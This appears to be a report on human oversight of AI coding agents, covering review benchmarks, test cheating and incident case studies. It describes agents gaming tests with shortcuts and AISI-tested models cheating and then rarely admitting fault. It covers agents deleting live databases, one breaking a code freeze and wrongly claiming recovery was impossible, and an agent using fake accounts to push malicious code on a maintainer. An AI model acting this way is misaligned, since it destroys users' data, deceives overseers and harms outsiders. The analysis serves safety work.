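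GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so the result doesn't establish that a model repeats its own blind spots. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude found 37.3% of the errors in its review and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64%, but it found less. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because it relied partly on Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

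Xiang and colleagues' results also suggest that a different model isn't always better at checking a program than the model that wrote it. Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failed programs, and Claude fixed 26 of them. Of Claude's 10 failed programs, each model fixed three.

Repeating a review with the same model catches far fewer additional bugs than it would if the reviews were independent. In the study of 1,000 pull requests, one review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 65.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge. Pooling five reviews raised this to 70.4%, at over five times the cost, whereas five independent reviews would have caught more than 99%. Some bugs were presumably hard to find on every attempt, and the agent that combined the reviews may also have thrown out correct findings. In another trial, that agent combined reviews from three different models and caught 66.8%, although one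 of those models had caught 70.0% alone.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they work from the same incomplete specification. If the specification is only "let customers cancel an order", even a model from another company won't know the shop's policy on half-shipped orders. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers and AI-written tests tend to repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code, and recommends a specification from people as an outside standard. It cites an industrial study in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from such specifications. Adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were right, but a written policy on half-shipped orders would at least give the reviewer something to compare the code with.

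### Passing the test without doing the task

StrongDM's agents passed tests with shortcuts such as `return true`, and an agent can also cheat on a more specific test. Suppose the web shop's test orders a lamp for $60 and a rug for $140, ships the lamp, cancels the order and expects a refund of $140. A function that refunds $140 for every cancelled order would pass. A second test with different prices would catch this, but an agent that can read both tests could write a special case for each. Even if an agent cheated like this in only 1% of runs, all of those runs might pass an automatic test.

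The UK's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute used another model to look for cheating in records of its tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute later asked the models about the cheating, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it did the task is therefore a poor substitute for checking its work.

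### What simulated tasks leave out

The agents in these experiments had nobody to ask. In a real hospital, a programmer who found a conflict between the budget and the safety goal would presumably take it to a doctor or a manager. An agent with someone to ask could do the same, but Srinivasan and colleagues measured only which compromise the agents chose. Their results don't show whether a team would have recognized that a person should make the choice, or whether the project manager would have passed a coder's question on to a person.

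The simulated projects were also short, with no year of maintenance for the sepsis program and no customer complaints about bad recommendations. In a real project, complaints might lead people to correct a fault that every agent had missed, but agents might also build more code on top of the fault before anyone noticed it.

The code review tests have a different gap, because they include only faults that somebody had recognized. *CR-Bench-v2* also left out bugs that a model judged impossible to infer from the code. Such tests would probably leave out a refund rule that works exactly as written but that the owner would never have chosen.

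## Incident reports: where human checks were missing or failed

Agents have also made mistakes on live systems, where, unlike in simulated tasks, people can lose their data. The people involved have usually tried to work out what happened afterwards, and their accounts can show which check was missing: a clear instruction, a restriction on what the agent could do, a review by a person, or somebody able to stop it.

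### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app for looking up business contacts. He was using Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and not to change any of it without his permission. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

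The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the app back to an earlier version. He tried it anyway and it worked, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by the technology site The Stack, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Dhanorkar and colleagues incorrectly list the case among irreversible errors.

Replit's chief executive apologized. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had "panicked", but that explanation came from the agent itself and is unreliable, since the agent was also wrong about the rollback.

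Lemkin's instruction was clear enough, but the freeze evidently placed no limit on the agent's ability to delete live data.

### Amazon's Kiro and a role with too much access

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the report, Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes. A senior employee described a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

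Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

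The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible, since the outage seems to have required both a bad repair chosen by the agent and a role with overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon also has a reason to blame the permissions, because it sells Kiro. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement over the second event.

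### A comparison that emptied a database

A similar incident happened to a developer on 28 July 2026, while Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database structure of a personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer had given the agent access to the live database. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

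Older versions of Prisma need a "shadow database" to make some comparisons. This is a disposable database that they empty at the start of each run. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that backups saved only part of the data. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

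The developer complained that older, weaker models had never wiped the database. If those models had the same access, their record was poor evidence of safety, because one wrong address could have caused the same loss at any time.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools for failures like this. Prisma, for which Madden was writing, emptied shadow databases without asking for confirmation, and only its documentation warned against using the live database's address. Madden also argues that warnings are a weak defense because error messages often name the override option, and an agent trying to finish its job will use it. The article promotes a new version of Prisma that doesn't need a shadow database, which would prevent this particular mistake. But blaming only the tool understates the agent's role, since it supplied the wrong address.

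### A maintainer refuses malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under unusually permissive conditions to find out what they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a setup error also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means.

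In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

Agents that cheat on tests usually affect only the results, but this one involved people outside the test. The maintainer didn't work for AISI and hadn't agreed to check its agents, yet became the last check on this one. The maintainer protected the project by refusing the code, but couldn't stop the agent from trying something else.

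AISI could stop the agents, and ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. But the behavior had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI also admits that it didn't reconsider the agents' internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. It concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A tired maintainer might have accepted the code. Automatically refusing strangers' pull requests, as the Pi project does, would depend less on one person's attention, but it also turns away honest contributors.

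### Would a permission prompt have stopped them?

The table gives a judgment on each incident. None of the reports tested these alternatives.

| | Permission prompt | Narrower access | Separate test environment | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably | Yes, if the agent couldn't change live data | Yes | A rollback did restore the data |
| Amazon | Uncertain | Yes | Only for trying out the repair first | Only if restoring was faster than rebuilding |
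| Prisma | Probably not | Yes, if the agent could reach only a test database | Yes | They restored part of the data |
| AISI | Only if somebody read the prompts | Yes, with restricted internet access | There was one, but it was open to the internet | No |

Of the users in these incidents, Lemkin would have been the most likely to reject an approval prompt. People accept more than 90% of the prompts they see in ordinary use, but he had just asked for no changes at all, so any request to make one should have surprised him.

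At Amazon, the agent Kiro may have asked for approval before the deletion. The company says that Kiro requests authorization by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. If so, somebody either approved the deletion or had changed the setting. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" fits a changed setting better. An engineer who saw the prompt might still have approved the deletion, since rebuilding an environment can be a reasonable repair and this engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

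The Prisma command would have been the hardest to judge, because it compares two databases, which sounds harmless. The developer would have had to notice that one of the addresses in the command belonged to the live database, and know what Prisma does to a shadow database. Prisma had already blocked agents from running its most destructive commands without a person's consent. Either that protection didn't cover this command or the developer was using an older version.

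In AISI's test, most people would have refused a request to create a fake account. But somebody would have had to read the prompts from 122 runs, each with many steps, and the test was meant to show what agents could do by themselves.

### Limits on access

All four agents could do something their task didn't require. Restricting access, as Willison recommends, prevents this even when nobody is watching. The web shop's owner could give the agent a login that works only on a copy of the shop with invented customers, so that even deleting every order there wouldn't affect a real one.

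An agent that isn't given the live login may still find it somewhere else. In April 2026 Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to Information Age, when critics told the founder that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The owner of the web shop would therefore have to keep the live login out of every file the agent can read.

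A test copy can also contain links to the original files. In September 2026 a developer reported telling Claude Code to make changes only in a copy of a project. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the copy, in which 614 folders were links to the working files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent followed these links while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The story is weaker evidence than AISI's report because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but other developers can check their own test copies for such links.

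Being able to interrupt the agent would have helped very little in either case. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the September deletion took 103 seconds. At a steady rate, that is about 470 working files a second, so a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700.

An agent that can't change the live system can't repair it either, so a person has to do the last step. Madden admits that many developers give agents their live credentials on small projects because it's convenient, and that no tool can stop a program from using credentials it has. Prisma is planning a service that would change the live database on the agent's behalf and take a backup immediately beforehand, so the agent would never need the login.

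### Undoing the damage

People who can undo an action keep some control over its outcome even if they check it only afterwards. Lemkin neither approved nor stopped the deletion, but he could reverse it. He nearly didn't, because the agent had told him it was impossible. Before an agent works on a system, it is therefore worth learning from a source other than the agent how to restore it.

A backup also has to survive the accident. PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* criticizes the lack of an independent copy. The database's hosting company later recovered the more recent data. The developer in the September case lost the project's files and their history, and Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files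 due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

Even a good backup can't restore data added after it was made. If the web shop backs up its orders at midnight and an agent deletes them at 6 p.m., the owner loses 18 hours of orders.

Some actions can't be undone by restoring a backup. If the cancel button has been refunding lamps that had already shipped, restoring last night's database won't bring back the money, and the shop will also lose its record of today's refunds. A backup also can't undo the effects of malicious code that strangers have already run, so AISI needed to stop its agents before they reached anyone outside.

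### What incidents can't show

These cases show how particular failures can happen. The Prisma case, for example, shows that one wrong address can turn a comparison into a deletion. A developer can act on that risk without knowing how often it happens.

Incident reports can't show how common such failures are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million agent sessions, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The collection also can't include unreported cases, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deletes everything than about one that gets a refund slightly wrong.

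AISI knows how many runs it made, and about 8% of them involved unsanctioned actions. But that rate comes from a test with open internet access, disabled filters and some faulty tasks. AISI warns that it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

Surveys give higher figures, but these are also easy to misread. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. But if AI writes 75% of a company's code and that code is as reliable as the rest, it will still cause about 75% of the outages that result from faulty code. A company that releases software often enough will probably have at least one outage, whoever writes the code.

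The incidents also don't show that teams without agents would fail less. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted services including Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and was more serious than the one involving Kiro. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

In November 2026, seven organizations had major outages within five days, including Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, which grounded all departures in the country. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Woodruff (2026) argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that people had designed, written and reviewed the software and networks that failed. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed its outage to a bug in a July fix. The bug had gone unnoticed for more than three months.

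AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of that month's outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Finding a flaw doesn't itself cause an outage, so these outages would count as failures of AI supervision only if agents had also written the repairs and nobody had checked them.

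A fair comparison of people and agents would count the failures of each when doing the same kind of work with the same access. Amazon may have the records for this, since it says it reviews operational errors even when they don't affect customers.
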